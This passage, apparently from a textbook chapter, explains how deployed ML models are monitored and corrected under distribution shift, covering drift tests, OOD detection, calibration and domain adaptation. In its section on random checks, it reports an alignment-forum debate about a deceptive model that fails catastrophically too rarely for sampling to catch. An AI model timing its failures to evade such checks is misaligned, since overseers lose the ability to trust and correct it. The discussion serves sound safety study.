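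These guarantees also assume that successive inputs are independent as long as nothing has changed. A real camera records night images in long runs. With the bet above, five night images in a row turn a stake of 1 into 32, so the alarm could go off at dusk on the first day. The operator would have to adjust the odds for the time of day, or sample images far enough apart that they are nearly independent. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested sequential detectors on real streams of forecasts, and one family raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The paper recommends counting a monitor's alarms on clean data before relying on its guarantee.

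### Harmless alarms and silent failures

Even a correct alarm may not matter, because how far the inputs have moved is a poor measure of harm. *dashi*, a software library for health data that Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) presented in *dashi*, uses the Jensen–Shannon distance:

√( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) ), with KL(P‖M) = Σ p(x) log₂( p(x) / m(x) )

M is an equal mixture of P and Q, and m(x) is the probability of x under M. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. An alarm set at 0.2 can miss a harmful shift. If the camera's night share rises from 10% to 20%, the error rate goes up from 3.8% to 5.6%, but the distance is only 0.12, so the alarm doesn't go off. If the night share instead falls from 10% to zero, the distance is 0.23 and the alarm goes off, even though the error rate drops to 2%.

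Real data can also shift in many features without a consistent loss of accuracy. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) looked for datasets in which a shift measurably hurt a model. In a fraud-detection dataset of 590,000 transactions, 190 of the 428 features differed between the earlier and later halves at a significance level of 0.001, but accuracy either did not fall or fell inconsistently.

Concept shift can cause the opposite problem. The inputs can stay the same, as with the swapped cats and dogs, and a test that compares only inputs will then raise an alarm no more often than its false-alarm rate. Fernández-Narro and colleagues call such cases silent failures, because the system keeps making predictions without a warning. Their example is a new treatment that changes how a disease progresses.

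If labels do arrive, the operator can monitor the model's errors directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that raises the expected loss too far above its level under normal conditions, so that harmless changes are excluded. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) makes the same distinction for automated risk decisions, where a benign shift should not trigger a costly intervention. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) applies the betting method to losses, but acknowledges that a monitor built on almost no assumptions about the shift can give little assurance about the future.

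### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels can take months to arrive. A lender learns whether a borrower has defaulted long after granting the loan, and a subscription service has to wait to see who cancels. In the meantime, operators can try to estimate the model's accuracy from the new inputs and an older labeled sample.

One method is importance weighting, which gives each labelled example the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), the ratio of its probability in the new data to its probability in the old. If the camera's night share has risen to 50%, each night image has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each day image a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The weighted error rate is

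0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 20% ≈ 11%

which is the right answer, and the operator has not labelled a single new image. A classifier that tells old data from new can supply the weights for more complicated inputs. With equal numbers of each, an input that it judges new with probability c has a weight of c/(1 − c). The method assumes covariate shift and a labelled sample that covers every kind of input that now occurs.

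Other methods estimate the model's accuracy on new inputs from its confidence. The operator finds a confidence threshold such that the share of labelled examples above it equals the model's accuracy on them. The share of new inputs above the same threshold is the estimate. This assumes that confidence is related to correctness in the same way on Q as on P, so the estimate will be too high if the model is confidently wrong at night.

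The observed inputs often don't show which assumption holds. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. Suppose recorded listening drops. People may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a faulty step in the data pipeline may have failed to match users with their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case they are no more likely to leave than before. The recorded data can shift in the same way in both cases, but the service may need to retrain the model in the first and repair the pipeline in the second.

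Leest and colleagues simulated both changes and compared three estimates of the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1. One estimate simply repeated the old score. Another used importance weighting. The last used optimal transport, which matches new inputs to labelled old ones and carries the labels over, on the assumption that only the recorded values have changed. The average errors were:

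| What changed | Repeat the old score | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each correction did well when its assumption held but did worse than no correction when the assumption failed. When both changes happened at once, trusting by default gave the best of the three estimates.

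Their remedy uses the logs that pipelines already keep, such as whether each match succeeded. They reproduce the logged fault on old, labelled data, reweight those data using only the features the fault didn't touch, and run the model on the result. For the streaming service with missing data, the resulting estimates of the model's accuracy were off by 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for ordinary importance weighting and 13.5 for repeating the old figure. However, for one measure on a set of loans, repeating the old score was slightly better. The researchers introduced the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, assumed that the operator had identified them correctly. Identifying faults will be harder in practice.

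A simulated twelve-week deployment shows the uses and limits of the estimates. In week 6, a failed match affected a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have gained little. A less conspicuous fault in the payment data mattered more. In week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled since the week before, the method failed to detect a sharp deterioration that none of the simulated faults had caused.

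### Retraining when the data drift

Some operators use measured drift to decide when to update the model. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) tests such a rule on 1.35 million loans. Each year, the rule measures the distance between recent and incoming data for each feature and averages the distances. If the average is below a lower threshold, the rule leaves the model unchanged. Between the lower and upper thresholds, it adjusts the model's probabilities when they have become inaccurate, and above the upper threshold it retrains the model.

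Over nine years, the rule retrained the model once and adjusted its probabilities twice. Rahman and Tabassum put the rule's total cost at 12 units, compared with 45 for retraining every year. (They count 5 units for retraining and 1 for an adjustment, so those three actions add up to 7, and the total may include the initial training.) The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, averaged 0.641 with the rule, 0.661 with yearly retraining and 0.608 with no updates. The rule achieved more than half of the AUC gain from yearly retraining at about a quarter of the cost. This is weak evidence for the approach, because Rahman and Tabassum used one dataset with nine yearly observations, and they chose the thresholds on the same years they used to judge the rule.

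A larger comparison favours retraining on a fixed schedule. Dasari ran 3,933 simulations with a simple linear classifier, using artificial data, network traffic and loans, and limited how many times each policy could retrain the model. On the artificial data, when the model stayed fixed between retrainings, a regular schedule beat a statistical drift detector by 9 percentage points after an abrupt change and by 16 during a gradual one. It also beat retraining whenever recent errors passed a threshold, by 8.6 and 9.8 points respectively. The threshold policy often reacted to noise and used up its retrainings before the real change came, and the drift detector detected little of the gradual change. These two policies did better than the schedule only when the data kept switching back and forth, and that margin could have been due to chance.

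Both of Dasari's triggers used the model's errors, with every label available immediately, so they had better information than a monitor that uses only inputs. When the model instead learned a little from every new labelled example, no retraining policy did noticeably better than never retraining. This result may not hold for large neural networks, and few applications get labels so quickly.

A detected change does not necessarily mean that retraining will help, as *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) also points out. Its trigger learns from recent forecast errors to predict whether performance is about to get worse. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* found that the automatic response to alarms did damage in its experiments, and that existing detectors don't come with a response that limits the harm when an alarm is wrong.

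### Labelling a random sample

If people can judge the model's answers, the operator can estimate its error rate more directly by having people label a random sample of deployment inputs and counting the model's errors. At an error rate of 11%, the model would get about 44 of 400 random images from the camera wrong, compared with the 15 expected from the held-out test. This method requires no assumption about how Q relates to P, and it detects concept shift as readily as any other kind.

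In *Learning the prior*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2020) proposed going further and training on such a sample. A developer could pay people to answer a random selection of the new questions, train the model on their answers and use it for the rest. The model then never has to apply what it learned from past questions to new ones, because people do that part.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that the main benefit was being able to check the model's answers. Random checks in deployment reveal its average behaviour there even if its training data came from a different distribution. Rohin Shah answered that this was ordinary validation, with the checked inputs as the test set and the unchecked ones as the population. The two largely agreed on the substance. Safety depends on the checked and unchecked inputs coming from the same distribution. Whether the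 training data do as well mainly affects how good the model is.

Hoeffding's bound therefore applies to Q if the inputs are selected at random, which rules out using customer complaints or the cases a reviewer finds interesting. Choosing the inputs after the model has answered also prevents it from behaving well only on the inputs that will be checked. The labels have to be right, which is easy for night images and much harder for a wrong argument that a person might find convincing. The result covers only the period from which the sample came.

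The main limit of random checks is that they can miss rare failures. If the model fails on a share r of inputs, the probability of finding no failure in 3,000 random checks is (1 − r)^3000, which drops to 5% when r is about 0.1%. So 3,000 clean checks give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. That rate is excellent for a camera, but a system that answers a million questions a day could still fail a thousand times a day. If a single failure could be catastrophic, the bound is of little use.

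Daniel Kokotajlo made this objection in the comments on Christiano's post. Suppose a model trains on N answers, then answers 10N more questions, and gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time. With N = 3,000, it has a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers in training and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Hubinger agreed that a deceptive model could do this. Christiano accepted that random sampling only bounds average quality and that failures too rare to appear in training need another remedy. Checking alone would be impractical, since it takes about 3 million checks without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million.

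## Recognising a single unfamiliar input

Random checks show how often a system fails, but they happen after the system has answered, so they can't prevent a rare catastrophe. Preventing one requires checking each input before the system acts on it. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a program scores each input and raises an alarm if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold the developer set.

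Safety engineers can use such an alarm to detect when a machine has left its operational design domain, the range of conditions for which they designed it. As Hodge and colleagues explain, the engineers' claim that the machine is safe holds only within this range. A car outside it may still drive well, but nobody has shown that it will. The alarm would also not detect some failures inside the range. For example, a model may fail to learn a traffic sign that was in its training images because of the training settings its developers chose. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not flag that sign, because it is familiar.

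### Scores from the model's output

Most detectors reuse the classifier they protect. For an input x, a classifier with K classes computes K numbers called logits, z₁ to z_K, and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k|x) = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The simplest score is the highest of these, the maximum softmax probability:

MSP(x) = max over k of p(k|x)

A classifier of cats and dogs should give a clear photograph of a cat a maximum probability near 1. An unfamiliar picture should match neither class well, so the probability should be spread more evenly between the two, which lowers the maximum.

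The energy score, which Weitang Liu and others proposed in 2020, keeps information that the conversion to probabilities discards:

E(x) = −ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits tend to be large when an input contains many patterns the network has learned, so the energy should be low for familiar inputs and higher for unfamiliar ones. Suppose a photograph gets logits of 10 for cat and 4 for dog, while a less familiar one gets 4 and −2. The gap is 6 each time, so both have a maximum probability of 99.8%. Their energies are about −10 and −4, so a threshold at −7 would separate them. But the usual training loss depends only on the gaps between logits, so standard training doesn't force their overall level to be high on familiar inputs.

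Neither score is reliable when an unfamiliar input contains whatever the classifier uses to tell its own classes apart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives the example of an airplane that a cat-dog classifier confidently labels as one or the other. If the classifier relies on pointed ears, for instance, the airplane's tailfin might be enough to trigger that label. The scores can also raise false alarms, because a familiar photograph that shows both a cat and a dog will have a low maximum probability too.

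### Measuring a detector

To evaluate a detector, researchers run it on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs and measure two rates. The true alarm rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that do. A more sensitive threshold raises both. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (AUROC) is the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

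Another common measure, FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, so a lower value is better. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, using the maximum probability, the energy and two similar scores. On average, over 60% of the unfamiliar images passed. On pictures of striped textures, which are not an ImageNet class, the scores did about as well as chance.

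They found the same weakness in BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was 96.3% accurate on its original dataset, but at the same kind of threshold, more than 95% of examples from the SNLI dataset and more than 92% from the QNLI dataset passed as familiar. This matters less for SNLI because it poses the same task with different sentences, and the model may well get many of them right.

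The area under the curve can also make a detector look more useful than it is, because it doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 40% of these inputs but also flags 5% of familiar ones. In 100,000 inputs, it will raise 40 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be real. If one input in ten were unfamiliar, nearly half of its alarms would be real.

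### Distance in the model's features

Just before the output, a neural network represents each input as a list of several hundred or more numbers, its features. A detector can measure how far these lie from the features of the training examples. The standard version uses the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here e(x) is the list of features for x, μ_c is the average list for class c, and Σ describes how features normally vary within a class. The result, d, is the squared distance to the nearest class in units of normal variation, and it should be large for unfamiliar inputs. With a single feature that averages 5 and has a standard deviation of 2, an input at 9 is two standard deviations away, so d is 4.

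Unfamiliar inputs often have features similar to those of the training data, because the network learns features that separate its own classes and may not capture other differences. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, and their features overlapped heavily. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs as unfamiliar gave an area under the curve of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

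To find out how much of the problem came from the features, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with this help, and with features from a very large vision model pretrained on internet-scale data, the area under the curve fell more than 0.05 short of 1 on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from classes outside the standard 1,000. The researchers call this error irreducible, though a more flexible classifier might remove some of it. No practical detector came close to the linear classifier's performance.

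Much of the remaining gap came from irrelevant features. If a new kind of input differs from the old in only a few directions among hundreds, normal variation in the others can hide the difference. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the area by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the researchers needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best directions for one collection did not carry over to others. For one model, using only the 32 directions that were best for detecting ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals.

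### Disagreement among several models

A developer can also train several models on the same data from different random starting points and see whether they agree. The training data constrain all of them to give similar answers on familiar inputs, but leave them freer to differ elsewhere. One measure of disagreement is

H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. If every model gives a blurry photograph a 50% chance of being a cat and a 50% chance of being a dog, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and so does each individual one, so the disagreement is zero. If half the models are certain of a cat and the other half are certain of a dog, the average is the same, but the individual entropies are zero and the disagreement is 1 bit. The measure can therefore tell an ambiguous picture from one on which the models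 have learned different rules, while the maximum of the average probability is 50% in both cases.

The method fails when the models make the same mistake, which is likely if they share an architecture and training data. Li and colleagues argue that, in theory, the range of models that fit the familiar data shrinks as those data accumulate, and with unlimited data only one would remain. Disagreement would then be zero for every input, even unfamiliar ones. In an experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, an approximate version of this method got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the training set grew.

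That experiment varied only a linear layer on top of fixed features, which makes it easy for data to determine a single answer. A large network is more flexible, so many versions of it might agree on everything in P and still disagree outside P's support, as Nickel's 100 film-rating models did on the missing ratings. An ensemble can therefore remain useful as data grows, but agreement among its members is weak evidence that an input is familiar.

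### Estimated density

A generative model, which learns to produce data like its training examples, offers a more direct approach. Many such models can estimate p(x), the probability density of an input x under P, without using labels or classes. A low density should indicate an unfamiliar input.

However, high density doesn't guarantee that an input is typical. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin, because nearly all sequences from this coin contain about 60 heads. A detector that used only the probability of the exact sequence would rate 100 heads as the most familiar. Similarly, generative models sometimes assign higher densities to pictures from an unrelated collection than to pictures like those they learned from.

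Even a perfect density estimate can be the wrong guide. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0, unfamiliar ones follow a normal distribution with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The true density treats −3 and +3 as equally strange, although +3 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Ranking values by their true density gives an area under the curve of about 0.86, while flagging the largest values gives about 0.92. By Bayes' rule, the best ranking uses

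p(x|unfamiliar) / p(x)

and the numerator depends on what the unfamiliar inputs are like, which data from P can't reveal. In their experiments with image features, making a density model fit the familiar data worse steadily improved its detection.

### What a detector can learn from familiar data

The same gap in the data underlies a set of impossibility theorems. Fang, Li and colleagues studied whether any method can have a general guarantee in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), and extended the analysis in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). In their setting, the developer has n labelled examples from P and none from the unfamiliar classes. In use, an unknown share α of inputs comes from those classes, and the method must flag them and classify the rest correctly. OOD detection is learnable for a given range of situations if, as n grows, some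 method's expected error approaches the lowest that its class of models can achieve, at a rate that holds across the whole range.

Except in trivial cases, no method meets this standard when the range includes every possible situation, because some familiar and unfamiliar inputs look the same. Suppose that 20% of familiar inputs and 20% of unfamiliar ones fall in a region where they look the same, and that α is the share of all inputs that are unfamiliar. Accepting everything in the region produces errors on 0.2α of all inputs, and flagging everything there produces errors on 0.2(1 − α). If α is 10%, accepting is better, with 2% errors against 18%. If α is 90%, the figures are reversed. Examples from P contain no information about α, so the developer can't use them to choose between the two rules, however many there are.

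Under mild conditions, the impossibility holds even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Roughly, this is because a class of models with limited flexibility can't represent every possible boundary. For some pairs of distributions, even its best boundary puts some inputs on the wrong side, and which boundary is best again depends on α.

Fang and colleagues also prove that, with fully connected neural networks and no overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs technically meet this condition, since each pixel has a limited number of values, but there are so many possible photographs that the theorem guarantees little about a training set of realistic size. More usefully, they show that detection is learnable for images whose content and style both differ clearly from those of the familiar ones. They conclude that nobody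 should expect a single algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that part of the pessimism comes from the standard of success. A uniform guarantee requires one sample size to suffice for every situation in the range, while a non-uniform guarantee lets the necessary size vary with the situation. Under the weaker, non-uniform standard, several of the negative results become positive, and they give algorithms for the cases where detection is learnable. A developer who doesn't know which situation applies may still not know whether the training set is large enough.

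These theorems mean that a guarantee has to rest on an assumption about what the unfamiliar inputs will be like, though they don't predict how well a particular detector will work on a particular camera. A developer who expects road signs from another continent can make a reasonable assumption, but doing so is much harder for the developer of a robot that may encounter anything a household contains.

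### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain answers

Regardless of what the theorems allow, Li and colleagues object to how most detectors work. An operator wants to know whether an input came from a different distribution. Most detectors instead use the classifier's output, which shows how uncertain it is about which label to assign, or its features, which show whether the input produces an unusual internal representation. Either can coincide with unfamiliarity without measuring it. When Li and colleagues tested whether output scores could distinguish ImageNet photographs that have several valid labels from photographs in ImageNet-OOD, the area under the curve was only about 0.6, because both groups made the classifiers uncertain.

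Several obvious fixes were of limited help. The researchers trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, because they resemble cups, but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Adding feature distance to output probability helped only in some cases.

Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to give equal probabilities to all classes on a collection of unrelated images, improved detection on most of the benchmarks with new classes. It also reduced accuracy on familiar objects under covariate shift by more than 10%, because the training made the classifier less confident on a wide range of images, including some that it would otherwise have labelled correctly.

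Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger models with broader pretraining generally detect unfamiliar inputs better, because they learn more features that might distinguish a new object. This only partly answers the objection, since performance on the harder comparisons improved slowly with scale and the largest model still made the same kinds of error.

A stronger reply is that an operator may care more about whether the answer will be wrong than about where the input came from. An X-ray from another hospital needs no alarm if the model reads it correctly, while an ambiguous X-ray from the original hospital may need one. Uncertainty about the label is relevant to detecting such errors. Li and colleagues partly agree, since they argue that under mild covariate shift a model should cope with the new inputs instead of merely flagging them. But the reply fails for the airplane, because any label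 the cat-dog classifier gives it will be wrong, and if the classifier is highly confident, label uncertainty won't reveal the error.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

When an agent acts over many steps, a detector has more chances to recognise an unfamiliar input, but the agent also has more time to do harm before the detector raises an alarm. In the CoinRun game from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the trained agent ran past a coin that had been moved and continued to the right-hand wall. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Danesh and colleagues let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations.

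Help improved the agent's results with every method tested. But with methods that used its internal state, the agent tended to ask for help only after something had already gone wrong. Analysis suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all. The agent had no need to track the coin in training because heading right had always been enough. A detector that reads the internal state can't detect a change in the position of something that state doesn't represent.

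Plaut describes a larger comparison that Czempin, Trinh and colleagues ran in 2026. In this one, a mentor plays the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. The researchers varied how often each method asked so that they could compare average reward at equal rates of asking. Their random baseline decides once, at the start of a level, whether to ask. An ensemble did not beat this baseline. One-class detectors, which learn a compact region around familiar data and flag whatever falls outside it, did not beat it either, whether they used the game's image or the agent's internal state.

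Two simple methods did better. In the first, the agent asks for help when the probability of its most likely action falls below a threshold. In the second, it asks with a fixed probability q at every time step, regardless of the input. The second method did best of all, although its only difference from the random baseline is that the agent can ask partway through a level.

The rule works because a long episode in this game suggests that the agent has missed the coin. With q at 1%, the agent has an 18% chance of asking within 20 steps and an 87% chance within 200. An agent that happens to run into the coin finishes the level quickly and seldom asks, while one that has reached the wall without the coin keeps playing, and the mentor eventually takes over.

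Plaut suggests that the sophisticated detectors failed because the shift was subtle. Most research on OOD detection uses new kinds of object or visibly different images, while here a small yellow coin was in a different place. This would explain why one-class detectors failed even on the full image, where the coin was visible. He points out that the time-based rule succeeds only because reaching the wall is harmless. If the wall killed the agent, the request would come too late, so he proposes testing a version of the game in which pursuing the wrong goal is fatal. Even the best methods had only moderate success in the existing version.

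### Confidence in language models

A detector can also use the probability that a language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Whether these probabilities reflect uncertainty depends partly on how the developer trained the model. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct. Earlier work found good calibration in base models, which have learned only to predict text, and poor calibration in chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations.

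Plaut, Khanh and Trinh (2025) tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They used the maximum softmax probability, which here is the probability of the letter each model chose. According to Plaut's summary, the chat models were poorly calibrated, and more capable chat models were no better calibrated, although earlier work had found that calibration improved with capability among base models. In both kinds of model, answers with higher probabilities were still more likely to be correct, and this relationship was stronger in more capable models. The chat models' probabilities therefore still contained information about uncertainty, although further training had distorted it.

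The two findings are compatible because a score can rank answers well even if its values are wrong. In Plaut's example, a model gives a probability of 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. It is badly calibrated, since its 0.8 answers are never correct, but a threshold at 0.85 separates right from wrong perfectly. The operator needs labelled questions to find that threshold, which may not suit a different kind of question. The test also measured correctness, not familiarity. A model can give a low probability on a familiar but difficult question, or a high one on an unfamiliar question. Answering multiple-choice questions is also much simpler than the long tasks people now use these systems for.

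*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses such tasks, in software engineering and database querying with SQL, to test whether agents ask a person for help when they can't resolve an uncertainty themselves. Its measure, Ask-F1, combines precision (the share of the agent's questions that were warranted) with recall (the share of warranted questions that the agent asked), so an agent scores poorly if it asks about everything or never asks.

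Reinforcement learning improved both on tasks the agents had not trained on, and the agents completed more of those tasks. Training only on SQL tasks also improved the questions an agent asked in software engineering, and vice versa. The paper presents this transfer as its strongest evidence that knowing when to ask is a general skill. That may be so, but both kinds of task involve code, and an agent can lack a necessary fact even in a familiar setting. A better Ask-F1 score doesn't establish that an agent would also ask when its instructions were complete but the situation was new.

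## Correcting a model for different data

An operator who knows the data have changed but can't switch the model off has to correct it, usually with plenty of new inputs and few or no labels for them. Each correction method assumes that some property of the training distribution P still holds in the deployment distribution Q, and the methods differ mainly in which property they assume.

### A bound on the error in deployment

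Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a classifier's error on Q. Let H be the set of models the developer could have trained, such as all linear classifiers with two possible labels. For any model h in H, let ε_P(h) and ε_Q(h) be its error rates on P and Q. Leaving out a margin for the limited number of inputs, the bound is

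ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + D(P, Q) + λ

The term ε_P(h) is the error that a held-out test estimates. D is a distance between the two sets of inputs. To compute it, take two models in H, find how often they disagree on inputs from P and how often on inputs from Q, and subtract. D is the largest difference that any pair of models can produce. The last term is the combined error of the best single model for both distributions:

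λ = min over h in H of [ ε_P(h) + ε_Q(h) ]

The proof compares h with that best model, h*. On an input from Q, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree, so ε_Q(h) is at most ε_Q(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on Q. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on P by at most D. On P, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most ε_P(h) + ε_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

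For the round-the-clock camera, the share of night images rises from 10% to 50%. Two models that agree by day and always disagree at night would disagree on 10% of P and 50% of Q, so D is 0.4 if H contains such a pair. The bound is 3.8% + 40% + λ, or at least 43.8%, while the true error rate is 11%. The bound is too loose to predict the camera's accuracy because it has to allow for a model that gets all the additional night images wrong, but it does show which quantities matter.

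An operator can estimate D approximately without labels by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. According to *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024), all known algorithms for computing such distances exactly take exponential time, even for simple sets of models. λ is harder to estimate because part of it is an error rate on Q, which nobody can measure without labels from Q. In the example of the swapped cats and dogs, D is zero because the inputs stay the same, and a perfect classifier's error on P is also zero. But any model that is right about a picture today is wrong about it tomorrow, so its two error rates add up to 100% and λ is 1. The bound therefore correctly allows for total failure, but the operator would need tomorrow's labels to find out that λ is 1.

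Klivans and colleagues studied algorithms that may refuse to produce a model if the deployment inputs fail a test, but must usually accept if those inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs. For several simple families of models, and training inputs with a known distribution such as a Gaussian, they found efficient algorithms that assume nothing about the deployment inputs. The guaranteed error of these algorithms includes a multiple of λ, and the researchers proved that no algorithm of this kind can avoid a term proportional to λ.

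Covariate shift guarantees little by itself. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) considers three assumptions: that the old and new inputs are similar, that some model in H is accurate on both distributions, and that every input keeps its correct output (covariate shift). Without labels from Q, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions. Covariate shift means that the correct outputs haven't changed, but the developer still doesn't know what they are for inputs the developer has never seen.

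Extra unlabelled data can help when the assumptions are strong enough. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the total number of examples needed can still grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of those examples can be unlabelled inputs from Q, which are often much easier to get than labels.

### Reweighting the training data

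Importance weighting, which earlier served to estimate a model's accuracy, can also train a model for Q. Let L(x) be a model's average loss on input x. Under covariate shift, L(x) is the same on P and Q, because x keeps its correct output. The expected loss on Q is therefore

Σ q(x) L(x) = Σ p(x) · [ q(x) / p(x) ] · L(x) = Σ p(x) w(x) L(x)

The middle step multiplies and divides by p(x), and the final expression is an average over P. So a developer can train for Q with examples from P by multiplying each example's loss by its weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

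For the camera, the weights are 0.56 for day images and 5 for night images. Unequal weights have a cost, because the result depends heavily on a few examples. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, measure this cost as a share of the sample. Expressed as a number of examples, the effective sample size is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

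Of 1,000 training images, 900 were taken during the day and 100 at night. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,778 ≈ 360. A weighted average over the 1,000 images is roughly as reliable as a plain average over 360 images drawn from Q. If only 10 were night images, each would have a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be about 40.

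If the training set has no night images, the method fails without warning. All 1,000 training images are day images with the same weight of 0.5, so the formula gives an effective sample size of 1,000, the highest possible value. But because the weights are equal, the weighted training is identical to ordinary training.

Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding a feature can never raise the effective sample size in the limit of a large sample. If 50 independent features each shift mildly enough to keep 90% of it, all 50 together keep 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so 1,000 examples carry about as much information as 5. Maia Polo and Vicente recommend reducing the number of features before weighting, which is sensible when the discarded features don't affect the label. If a discarded feature does affect the label and its distribution has shifted, the label may depend on the remaining features differently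 in deployment than in training, in which case discarding the feature has turned a covariate shift into a concept shift.

Another remedy is to cap the weights. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) justifies this kind of clipping by showing that large squared weights make the weighted loss unstable. With a cap of 2, the effective sample size for the camera rises from 360 to about 720, which makes training steadier. But night images now carry only 29% of the total weight instead of 50%, so the model is trained for the wrong mix of images. Developers also have to estimate the weights, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing theory assumes either that the weights have an upper limit or that they are known exactly.

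Weighting also has less effect in large neural networks than the derivation implies. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs while weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed the networks' answers early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weightings gave results indistinguishable from no weighting. When a model is too simple to fit every example, the weights affect which examples it gets wrong. A large network can get every training example right, which leaves no training errors for the weights to shift.

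Stopping training early preserves some of the effect of weighting. So does L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, but the effective weighting then depends on the size of the penalty, and Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose it. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reached consistent conclusions in a small replication. For the camera, weighting the 100 night images by 5 might change little if the network already labels all 100 correctly, so collecting more night images would be a more reliable remedy.

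Weighting cannot correct concept shift. In the example of the swapped cats and dogs, p(x) and q(x) are equal, so every weight is 1 and the correction does nothing. The operator may also be unable to tell whether weighting will help. Ben-David and colleagues prove that there are pairs of problems with indistinguishable data in which weighting greatly improves the model in one and makes it much worse in the other.

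### Correcting for a change in the labels

Under label shift, the operator can work out the new label frequencies from the model's own answers. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* sets out the method. Suppose that a classifier flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of patients without it. If it flags 13.5% of this month's patients, the share r who have pneumonia satisfies

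0.90 r + 0.05 (1 − r) = 0.135

so r is 10%. With more than two labels, the operator solves one such equation for each label, using a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true label (a confusion matrix).

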